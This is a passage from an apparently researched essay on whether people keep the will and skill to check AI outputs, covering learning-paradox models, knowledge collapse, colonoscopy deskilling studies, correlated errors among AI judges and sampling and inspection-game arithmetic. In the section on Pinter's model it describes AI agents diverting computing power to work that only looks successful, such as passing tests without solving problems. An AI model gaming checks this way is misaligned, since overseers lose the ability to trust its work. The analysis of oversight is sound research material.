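| 12% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.49 |

People keep switching to the AI until only about 12% still find things out themselves. Asking the AI and finding out for oneself are then both worth 0.7, the same as what everyone had before the AI arrived. If the share falls below 12%, the AI becomes less accurate and some people go back to finding things out. People do replace lapsed effort in this model, but only after the AI's accuracy has dropped from 95% to 70%. The point where switching stops depends on how much an error harms the person asking, and harm to others doesn't affect it.

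Two changes to the assumptions matter a lot. If the AI writes 60% of the text that the next version learns from, about 31% of people have to keep finding things out. If people differ in how hard they find learning, many of them do gain from the AI, so the strict paradox depends on everyone having the same learning cost. In an example with the same average cost of 0.3, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and the people who find learning hardest gain the most.

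The paradox also disappears when checking reduces a person's payoff only slightly. If people can ask the AI, check its answer at a loss of 0.05, and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, the average payoff settles at 0.93. This outcome is stable as long as a check reduces the payoff by less than 0.21. The result assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer when they check, and the researcher tested it only in simulations.

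In another model, people who stop doing the work themselves leave everyone worse off than before. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study pairs of people who share the benefits of a joint project. Each person can do their share of the work, use AI or do nothing, and the AI's work gets worse as more people use it, because it increasingly learns from its own output. In one of their examples, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.50 to 2.25. People who still do the work gain as much from their own effort as before, but they gain less from their partners' effort.

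Baumann and colleagues prove that average welfare always falls when people would have done the work without AI and some still do it once AI is available. The proof assumes that AI's work is never better than a person's, which is no longer true of many tasks.

### An AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) used a simulation of 1,000 people to test whether copying an AI that has learned from the whole population is safer than copying one person. The right behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who tried to work it out themselves succeeded about 63% of the time, after a penalty for doing so. They could instead copy another person or an AI whose knowledge matched the population's average at the previous step. People who had the right behaviour were more likely to survive, and newcomers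 inherited the survivors' way of learning.

In the long run, the AI made no difference to how well the population understood its world. This remained true when the researchers made copying other people harder or less reliable, which gave the AI a greater advantage.

Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone greatly reduced reliance on it but left the population's understanding unchanged. Letting people see the AI's answer and then override it did help, though less when the world changed very quickly.

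The override result generously assumes that people always know when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, someone who tries the problem herself whenever it is wrong will be right about 85% of the time. But in the puzzle experiments described earlier, people who consulted a wrong AI adopted its answer about 80% of the time. If she recognises only a fifth of the AI's errors, she will be right about 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% she would get by accepting every answer.

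Updating the AI less often did little harm up to a point, but very rare updates left the population with outdated knowledge. The most successful change to the AI was letting it learn about the world directly. If this learning took few resources and was usually accurate, the population's understanding improved substantially, even when people could not override the AI. If the AI often drew wrong conclusions, people did worse unless they could override it. Overriding helped less when relying on the AI also weakened people's own ability to learn.

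Frequent updates may do harm in other settings. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a wide range of conditions. Several AIs trained on local or specialised data do improve learning.

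Another option is to help people choose when to learn for themselves. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that this resolves a variant of the paradox when the choice accounts for the cost and success of each way of learning. But people in its user study chose poorly when they had to pick an assistant themselves.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

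In Rogers' model, learning becomes more attractive as other people give it up. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model in which learning can become less attractive as others give it up.

People in the model need both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about her patient, and the specific knowledge is useless without the general. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about this patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She gets the full benefit of what she learns about the patient but almost none of the benefit of what she adds for other doctors, so she ignores that contribution when deciding how hard to work.

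Then an AI arrives that gives accurate advice about each patient. The doctor has less reason to investigate, so she investigates less. Her patient may still do better, because the advice makes up for the lost effort. But she and her colleagues now add less to general knowledge, which also becomes outdated as diseases and treatments change. The next generation of doctors starts with less general knowledge. That makes specific knowledge less useful to them, so they have even less reason to investigate.

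If X is the stock of general knowledge, E is what everyone's effort adds and S is how much the world changes in each period, the next period's stock X′ follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + S

When X is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X², so halving X cuts the effort needed to about a quarter. Halving X also lowers the reward for effort by about 29%, so people put in less. Whether their effort falls faster than the effort needed depends on its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1%.

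| Elasticity of effort | Effort left after knowledge halves | Effort needed to stop the decline | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Knowledge recovers |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Borderline |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 | Knowledge keeps falling |

A trap exists only if the elasticity is above 4. Even then, a society with enough general knowledge can keep that knowledge as long as the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, general knowledge falls to zero whatever its starting level, and a small improvement in the AI can abruptly change the long-run outcome.

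If effort is less elastic, there is no trap. Better AI still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy it makes people worse off, but the decline is gradual and knowledge recovers from temporary losses. The figure of 4 also depends on the model's payoff, where a prediction succeeds if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. A different payoff could give a different number.

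Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could make AI advice less precise so that people still have reasons to learn. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always makes society better off. Better sharing seems the more practical remedy, since developers don't want to sell a worse product.

The model is about learning in general, so it applies to oversight only indirectly, but it does show when lapses might spread. If one of two reviewers stops checking a refund, the other's check becomes more valuable. But if colleagues stop updating the record of how discounts work, each check becomes harder and finds less, so a reviewer may stop checking too. Reviewers are therefore more likely to make up for a lapsed duplicate check than for the loss of the shared knowledge that makes checking possible.

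### Professional norms and older experts

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi argue that it probably varies widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be liable for their mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because an AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, since they mention minimum years of medical training as something that makes effort less elastic.

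This is a good reason to doubt that medical knowledge will vanish, but a weaker reason to expect doctors to keep checking AI outputs. A licence shows that a doctor has learned medicine, but it doesn't make her examine each scan independently. In the earlier experiments, trained physicians made more errors when the AI's advice was wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, has added much to what biologists know. AI can also help a doctor turn an unusual case into a published report, so each hour of her effort adds more to what others know. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include AI-generated data, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but accurate advice can still reduce it unless the AI's data can fully replace what people learn.

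The model consists of identical people who each live for one period. In another reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older experts, who maintain and pass on knowledge whether or not it helps with their own next decision. She borrows the idea from anthropologists who argue that grandmothers shaped human evolution by helping to feed and raise the young. AI advice would not discourage these experts, because they don't do this work for the help with decisions that AI replaces.

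The mathematics supports her in one respect, because general knowledge can't fall to zero if older experts add even a small fixed amount each period. By the equation above, adding 1% of the largest possible stock each period would let them keep the stock at nearly 10% of that maximum without help from anyone else. A fall from a high level to 10% would still be a disaster. Today's older experts also learned their fields before AI could do much of the work, and the argument doesn't show who will take over from them.

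### When readers stop visiting the source

News organisations produce information that almost anyone can use without paying. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model publishers who fund reporting with advertising income from readers' visits. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade*, reports that Stiglitz told Fortune the paper extends the Grossman–Stiglitz model to AI.

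AI has two effects in the model. It makes existing information easier to find and use, which may raise or lower the amount of new reporting. It also answers readers' questions directly, so they visit publishers less often. This second effect always reduces reporting, and with less existing information to build on, new reporting becomes less valuable or more expensive. The numbers that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose to illustrate their model give these results:

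| Share of readers' time that AI and other platforms take | Long-run stock of information (first row = 100) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 40% | 81 |
| 50% | 57 |
| 51% | 0 |

The sudden collapse between 50% and 51% shows how a modest decline could become a complete one without much warning. It is not a forecast, because the researchers picked the numbers to draw a graph.

The AI's mistakes delay this outcome. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that readers still visit original sources because they can't fully rely on AI, and that they have less reason to as AI becomes more accurate. Obvious errors probably also prompt people to check an AI's answers.

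In a version of the model that includes false stories, having fewer checkers can also lead publishers to produce more false stories. Using the same illustrative numbers, and assuming false stories cost half as much to produce as true ones, publishers produce only true stories when half of readers can spot false ones. If that share drops to 40%, about 56% of new stories are false.

That result takes the share of discerning readers as given. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, suggests making that share depend on the cost of verification. More readers might then check stories as false ones became common, which would offset some of the damage. Li also notes that news is unusually fragile because its funding depends on attention. Scientists and companies have other incentives to produce information, such as patents, grants and subscriptions, though these incentives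 could also weaken if people get most of their knowledge through AI.

### Companies that buy verification

Companies have more reason than their reviewers to replace lapsed checks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to work that only looks successful, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The companies can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes this less rewarding for the agent.

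In Pinter's model, companies buy verification, which is a counterexample to the idea that nobody will pay for checks. They also don't always buy too little. When every company verifies more, AI agents do more useful work, companies compete harder for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, so each company gains less from verification than it expected. If this wage effect were the only effect, society would be slightly better off with less verification than companies choose.

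But companies neglect risks that they all share. In the model, diverted computing power raises the chance of an event that harms the whole economy, and each company is too small to affect that chance noticeably. Suppose such an event would cost each of 1,000 companies $1 million, and that $50 of extra verification by one company makes it less likely by one in a million. That company would save only $1 on average, so it doesn't spend the $50, even though all the companies together would save an average of $1,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly distinguishes the amount of verification that companies choose from the amount that would be best for society.

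Even with a shared risk, Pinter finds that more verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, because the effect on wages may outweigh the added safety. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification does help, because useful output stays about the same at first while agents divert less computing power and the shared risk falls.

How much this matters depends on the size of the shared risk, which nobody knows. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of computing power and that the chance of a shared loss would be at most about 1.3%. However, two of their more pessimistic scenarios implied chances of about 68% and 83%. These figures are based on AI systems' guesses about AI systems, so they are weak evidence of the true risk.

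Competition between AI developers might provide some of the missing discipline, a possibility that Pinter leaves for later research. A company could switch to a developer whose agents divert less. Switching would help with errors that differ between developers' AIs, but it can't protect a company from a weakness that all of them share.

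## Who will still be able to check

A company that pays for verification still needs people who can do it. Most of the lapses described so far concern willingness. The reviewer could have opened the customer's contract, but she trusted the agent or had little to gain from looking. A bonus or a new rule might bring that check back within weeks. But if she has forgotten how the discount rules work, or never learned them, a bonus won't help, and training a replacement may take years. To tell the two problems apart, the company could test her on old cases without showing her the AI's answers, giving her plenty of time and a reward for each error she finds. If she still misses errors, she probably lacks the skill to find them.

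### Skills that people keep by using them

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can erode this ability. In the industrial plants she described, operators who had once controlled the process by hand now mostly watched a computer do it. Their remaining job was to notice when the computer failed and take over, which required skills they no longer practised. They would also have to take over when something unusual was going wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

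Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience, because people understand and remember such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practice on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. But employers have less reason to pay for training when failures are rare.

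*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies a similar argument to today's AI and calls the problem the Missing Junior Loop. Juniors learn by doing routine work alongside experts and seeing which details the experts ignore. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, firms need fewer juniors, and fewer people become experts who can check the AI. In the paper's model, expertise S changes at the rate

δ·E^γ·P^(1−γ) − d·S

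Here E is time spent on education, P is time spent on practice, and d is the rate at which expertise fades. γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and δ sets the speed of learning. Because the model multiplies education by practice, no amount of education can make up for having no practice.

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work that people used to practise on. In the long run, expertise falls to these shares of its former level:

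| | Theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) | Theory matters more (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the lost practice | 32% | 63% |
| Simulations replace it, each hour worth half an hour of real work | 74% | 89% |

The loss would take a long time to show. If expertise fades by 5% a year, about 73% of it would remain after ten years, even in the case where it eventually falls to 32%.

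These figures depend on an assumed formula. The paper also cites evidence that demand for entry-level workers has declined in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests fewer people are getting the practice, but it doesn't show how good the next generation of experts will be.

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes more direct evidence about learners, from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better at mathematics during practice, but in a later exam without the tutor they did worse than students who had never had it. A tutor that gave hints but not answers did not have this effect, so the harm seems to come from letting the AI do the exercise.

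### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 27.6 years of experience on average. It compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with three months afterwards. In the second period, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors worked both with and without it.

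| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, this was an observational study that compared two periods, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that this workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three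 months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits, in which case the study would be evidence about their willingness more than their ability.

The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Yet the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. A simpler explanation than lost skill is that patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered detection with or without AI. It is also possible that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' skills so much that its help could not make up for the loss.

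Any loss may also have been limited to less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, though the study was too small to rule out a considerable change.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who expects the AI to point out growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, which could benefit patients. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. An overseer needs the same abilities. They recommend that doctors practice regularly with the AI off and that hospitals measure performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask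 for better trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Sánchez reviewed the medical literature in 2026 and found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Other colonoscopy studies have found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The margin of error was just narrow enough to rule out a proportional drop as large as the Polish one. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and was 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared after adjusting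 for the mix of patients.

Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who had AI yesterday may search less carefully today, then search carefully again once she knows it is gone. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. The experienced doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it made no detectable difference to them even while it was on.

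*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But ordinary improvement in that time could have hidden some loss of skill, and the researchers say in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much for definitive conclusions.

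Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, in a study of only six. Still, the result is a reminder that when an AI highlights a suspicious spot, the trainee does the examination herself, while an agent that writes a whole program leaves a trainee programmer much less to practise.

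In theory, the best performers may lose the most skill. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models workers who get more out of AI the more skilled they are. In the model, the more skilled workers therefore hand over more of their thinking, and eventually have less unaided skill than people who started below them. The two Polish centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 points. But a centre tends to do worse after an unusually good period by chance alone, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

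The colonoscopy evidence makes a temporary lapse plausible, but a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors remains unproven. We can learn little from this evidence about people who will start their careers with AI that can do most of the job.

### Checks that are easier than the work

How much this matters depends on how much skill a check requires. Osano distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort, without redoing the work. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and see that they do.

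An unbounded check has no such shortcut. If an AI predicts that a population will keep growing exponentially, a checker has to judge whether growth will level off, which takes roughly the knowledge needed to build the model. Osano argues that checking often takes more knowledge than building, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

Some bounded checks can only rule answers out. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1 will catch an answer of 1.3 but not an incorrect answer of 0.3. At the billing company, anyone can see that a refund shouldn't exceed what the customer paid. A $50 refund on the $80 order passes that test, although the right refund is $40. A reviewer who has lost her skill can therefore still catch gross errors while missing subtle ones, and the errors she catches may reassure her employer.

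Judging a mathematical proof is normally an unbounded check. Osano cites research in which undergraduates judged proofs by features such as format and symbols instead of logic. Proof checkers such as Lean make most of this check bounded. A human or AI writes every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean confirms that each step follows from the rules. A person can then rely on the result without being able to come up with the proof or even follow it.

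Checking a proof in Lean is most useful when the result surprises experts. If experts were the only check, they might doubt the proof because they didn't expect the result. Once Lean has confirmed the steps, nobody has to weigh the author's reputation against the experts'.

Mathematicians can also confirm a result by proving it again in their own way. This is close to an unbounded check, since the checker needs enough expertise to construct a proof.

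Even with Lean, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. That takes expertise, though the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. For the billing agent, this step is most of the problem. A proof checker could confirm that the code follows a written discount rule in every possible case, but not that the rule matches the contract the customer signed.

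### Whether another AI can do the checking

Where no bounded check exists, a company could have a second AI check the first instead of training more people to do it. This adds little if both AIs fail on the same cases, and several studies have measured how often different AIs do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, after allowing for agreement by chance. The allowance is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement beyond that suggests a shared weakness.

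They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right compared with the Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, this preference for similar models persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

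Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge had to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined verdicts provide about as much statistical information as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
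|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Judges' errors were nearly independent when a leading model was paired with a small one (the average correlation was 0.07), but not when the judges merely came from different companies. Suppose errors in other work overlap to the same extent, and a leading model is wrong 8% of the time. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a second leading model would catch about 40% of the first one's errors. A small model would catch about 55%, but it would raise around nine times as many false alarms.

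Some of the measured correlation among leading models' errors may not be real, because some reference answers are probably wrong. Suppose several judges are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, but 4% of the reference answers are wrong. The judges will usually be marked wrong together on that 4%, and the measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.4.

Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation hardly changed. But they ran the test on the small models, which already disagree with the reference answers more than a third of the time. For a model that is nearly always right, a few wrong reference answers can account for much of its apparent error rate. The same problem could explain part of the trend Goel and colleagues found.

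Forecasts avoid the problem of wrong reference answers because they are scored against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But an unforeseeable event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, and the human figure comes from earlier research. The comparison therefore probably shows that the models reason similarly, but not how much more similarly than people answering the same questions.

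Checking with a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

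However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that a low correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors, since accuracy matters too. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong on about 0.6% of cases. Two independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4%. So more accurate AI checkers can let fewer errors through even if they catch a smaller proportion of them. But comparing the AIs' answers won't reveal the consistent errors they still share.

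### What AI checkers still need from people

General ability doesn't make an AI good at every kind of check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable judge tested, came last at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. This ranking comes from a repeat of the test with only 50 such pairs, and the judges' scores were close, but the main test showed a similar pattern. A company that picks its AI checker by general ability could therefore get one that is worse at some checks.

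Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Supplying those answers is easy where a bounded check exists, but elsewhere it takes people who could do the work themselves. A company that uses AI checkers may need fewer experts, but it will still need some.

Experts who supply such answers may also be helping to replace themselves, because their corrections to an AI become training data that helps it do more of their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refused to take part would change little, because a competitor could sell much the same knowledge. This prediction comes from an economic model, and experts might instead move on to harder problems. But if their jobs become scarcer, fewer people will have a reason to spend years becoming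 experts.

The history of calculators gives some grounds for optimism. On balance, calculators did not destroy mathematical competence as people had feared, and schools shifted their emphasis from hand computation to number sense. Osano replies that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and the machine could only calculate, so people still had to formulate problems and construct proofs. Today's AI can attempt all of this, and a novice may not notice when it is wrong.

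Osano concedes that nobody knows whether people have to learn by doing the work unaided, or whether AI could help them build the same understanding another way. In the meantime, Osano proposes that students hand a kind of work over to AI only once they can verify it. The billing company could apply this rule to its juniors. Before a junior may approve the agent's discount changes, she would write some herself and show that she can find the errors in the agent's versions.

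## How much independent checking must remain

A reviewer who can find the agent's errors still has to know how many of its changes to check. Premise 5 is that below some level of checking, an overseer can't tell a reliable AI from one that has become unreliable. That level depends on the purpose of the checks. The billing company may want to stop wrong refunds before customers receive them, measure how often its agent is wrong, or discourage someone from cutting corners.

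The minimums come from standard calculations in sampling and inspection theory. They are not published estimates for any AI system, and the billing company's figures are still invented.

### Catching errors one by one

If reviewers check a random share v of the outputs and catch a share d of the errors in them, the error rate falls from p to p(1 − v·d). To bring it down to a target t, they have to check at least

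v = (1 − t/p)/d

Suppose a company's AI agent gets 2% of its changes wrong, the company will tolerate 0.5%, and a reviewer who checks a faulty change catches the error 80% of the time. Reviewers then have to remove three-quarters of the errors, so they have to check 0.75/0.8, or about 94%, of all changes. This share doesn't depend on the number of changes, so if the agent makes 100 times as many changes, the company needs 100 times as many checks.

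The share falls quickly as the AI approaches the target, from 62.5% at an error rate of 1% to about 21% at 0.6% and zero at 0.5%. A company whose AI meets the target can therefore stop checking for this purpose, as the case for deferring implies. But it has to know that the error rate is 0.5% and find out if an update changes that.

### Measuring reliability

The chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p·d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a company needs about

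n = 3/(p·d)

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because the company accepts a 1-in-20 chance of finding nothing. At an error rate of 1% and d = 0.8, it needs about 375 checks. That number is the same whether the agent has produced ten thousand outputs or ten million, because each random check still has a 0.8% chance of finding an error. The number of checks can therefore matter more than the fraction of outputs checked, just as the amount of active money can matter more than its fraction of the market in setting share prices.

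*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this calculation to flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a test that lets the agent see the answers. To rule out a flaw that affects more than 5% of an agent's runs, reviewers who catch 80% of affected runs have to check about 75 runs and find nothing. An automated scanner that catches half of affected runs has to check about 120.

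The formula assumes that each check is a separate test. In *VeRA* (2026), an audit found no errors in 209 computer-generated variants of mathematics problems, which would rule out an error rate above 1.4%. But variants of the same problem shared an answer program, so a mistake in the program could affect all of them. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%. Similarly, the billing company learns less from checking 375 refunds under one standard contract than from checking 375 under different contracts.

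Finding one error doesn't show whether the AI is getting worse. To tell whether the observed error rate has risen from 1% to 2%, the company needs about 1,180 checks, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise. It would expect to find about 12 errors at a 1% rate and 24 at a 2% rate, and would raise the alarm at about 18.

This is hard for a small company. If its agent makes 1,000 changes a month, even checking all of them for a month isn't enough. At 100 checks a month, the company needs about a year, and the developer will probably have updated the agent by then. The company has to finish a certain number of checks before the agent is updated, which can mean checking most of the agent's output.

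An overall error rate can also hide one kind of work that the AI does badly. If the agent does 20 kinds of work, the company needs 375 checks of each, or 7,500 in total. If it wants 95% confidence in all 20 results together, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which doubles the number to about 750 checks of each kind. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) recommends this method for audits that support several claims.

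Very rare errors are almost impossible to measure by sampling. An error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs takes about 375,000 checks to find, which would cost almost $1.9 million at $5 each. No company would pay that to find a $1,000 billing error. If a single error could kill people, a company would probably also need other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a limit on what the AI can do.

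The company also has to keep its definition of an error the same. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations, and found that the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. If a new auditor is stricter than the last one, the AI will seem to have got worse. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. In the same study, a run of 115 notes gave a range of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share flagged, which is too wide to distinguish two products ten points apart.

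### Discouraging people who cut corners

Some errors get through because somebody chose not to look. Suppose the billing company pays a contractor to check refunds by hand, and the contractor could save effort by approving the AI's answers unread. Let g be what the contractor gains if nobody notices and F what it loses if the company catches it. If the company rechecks a share v of the work, and a recheck exposes the cheating with probability d, cheating brings in g(1 − v·d) on average and costs F·v·d. It stops paying once

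v ≥ g/(d(F + g))

If g = 1, d = 0.8 and the penalty F is 9, the company has to recheck 12.5% of the contractor's work. It would have to recheck only 1.25% if the penalty were 99, and 62.5% if the penalty were 1. Large penalties can therefore replace many checks, but only if the contractor can afford to pay them.

The formula gives the rate that would deter the contractor, but the company may not want to keep checking at that rate. Game theorists study this conflict as an inspection game. They first applied such games to arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey, also covers accounting and environmental surveillance. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to break the rules, each without seeing the other's choice.

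If the contractor never cheats, checking wastes money, so the company stops. Cheating then becomes profitable, so the contractor starts, which makes checking worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. The only stable outcome is for each to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, solve the case where inspectors sometimes miss violations. The inspector checks at the rate that makes cheating break even, which is 12.5% in the example. The violation rate settles at c/(d·L), where c is the cost of a check, d is the chance that a check catches a violation, and L is what the inspector gains by catching one. With c = $5, d = 0.8 and L = $1,000, the violation rate is 0.625%. This equals the company's threshold for checking an AI, because the company is indifferent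 between checking and not checking only when violations are at that threshold. A company that decides about each check separately can therefore hold cheating at 0.625% but no lower.

In this solution, raising the penalty reduces how often the inspector has to check but doesn't change how often people break the rules. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute this surprising result to George Tsebelis. It holds only if the inspector doesn't keep the fine. In their own version the inspector keeps it, so L includes the fine and larger fines reduce violations.

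*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the same reasoning to work out how many passengers to check for tickets on Munich's public transport. Inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The share who travel without a ticket then settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine. For example, with a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and checks that cost €1.20 each, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, and 2% will travel without a ticket, so the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks.

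In 1997, however, Munich's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, although the rate of checks was roughly what the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks weren't truly random, and habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A contractor who can guess which refunds the company will recheck has the same advantage.

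Deterrence works only on parties that respond to the risk of getting caught. An agent that misunderstands the discount rule makes the same mistake whether or not anyone checks. The AI agents in Pinter's model are more like the contractor, because they divert less computing power when hidden tests make doing so less rewarding.

### When checks catch fewer errors

The experiments on automation bias suggest that a d of 0.8 is too high for people who have seen the AI's answer. Halving it to 0.4 changes the minimums as follows.

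| Purpose | d = 0.8 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% | 94% of outputs | Impossible |
| Find at least one error if 1% of outputs are wrong | 375 checks | 750 checks |
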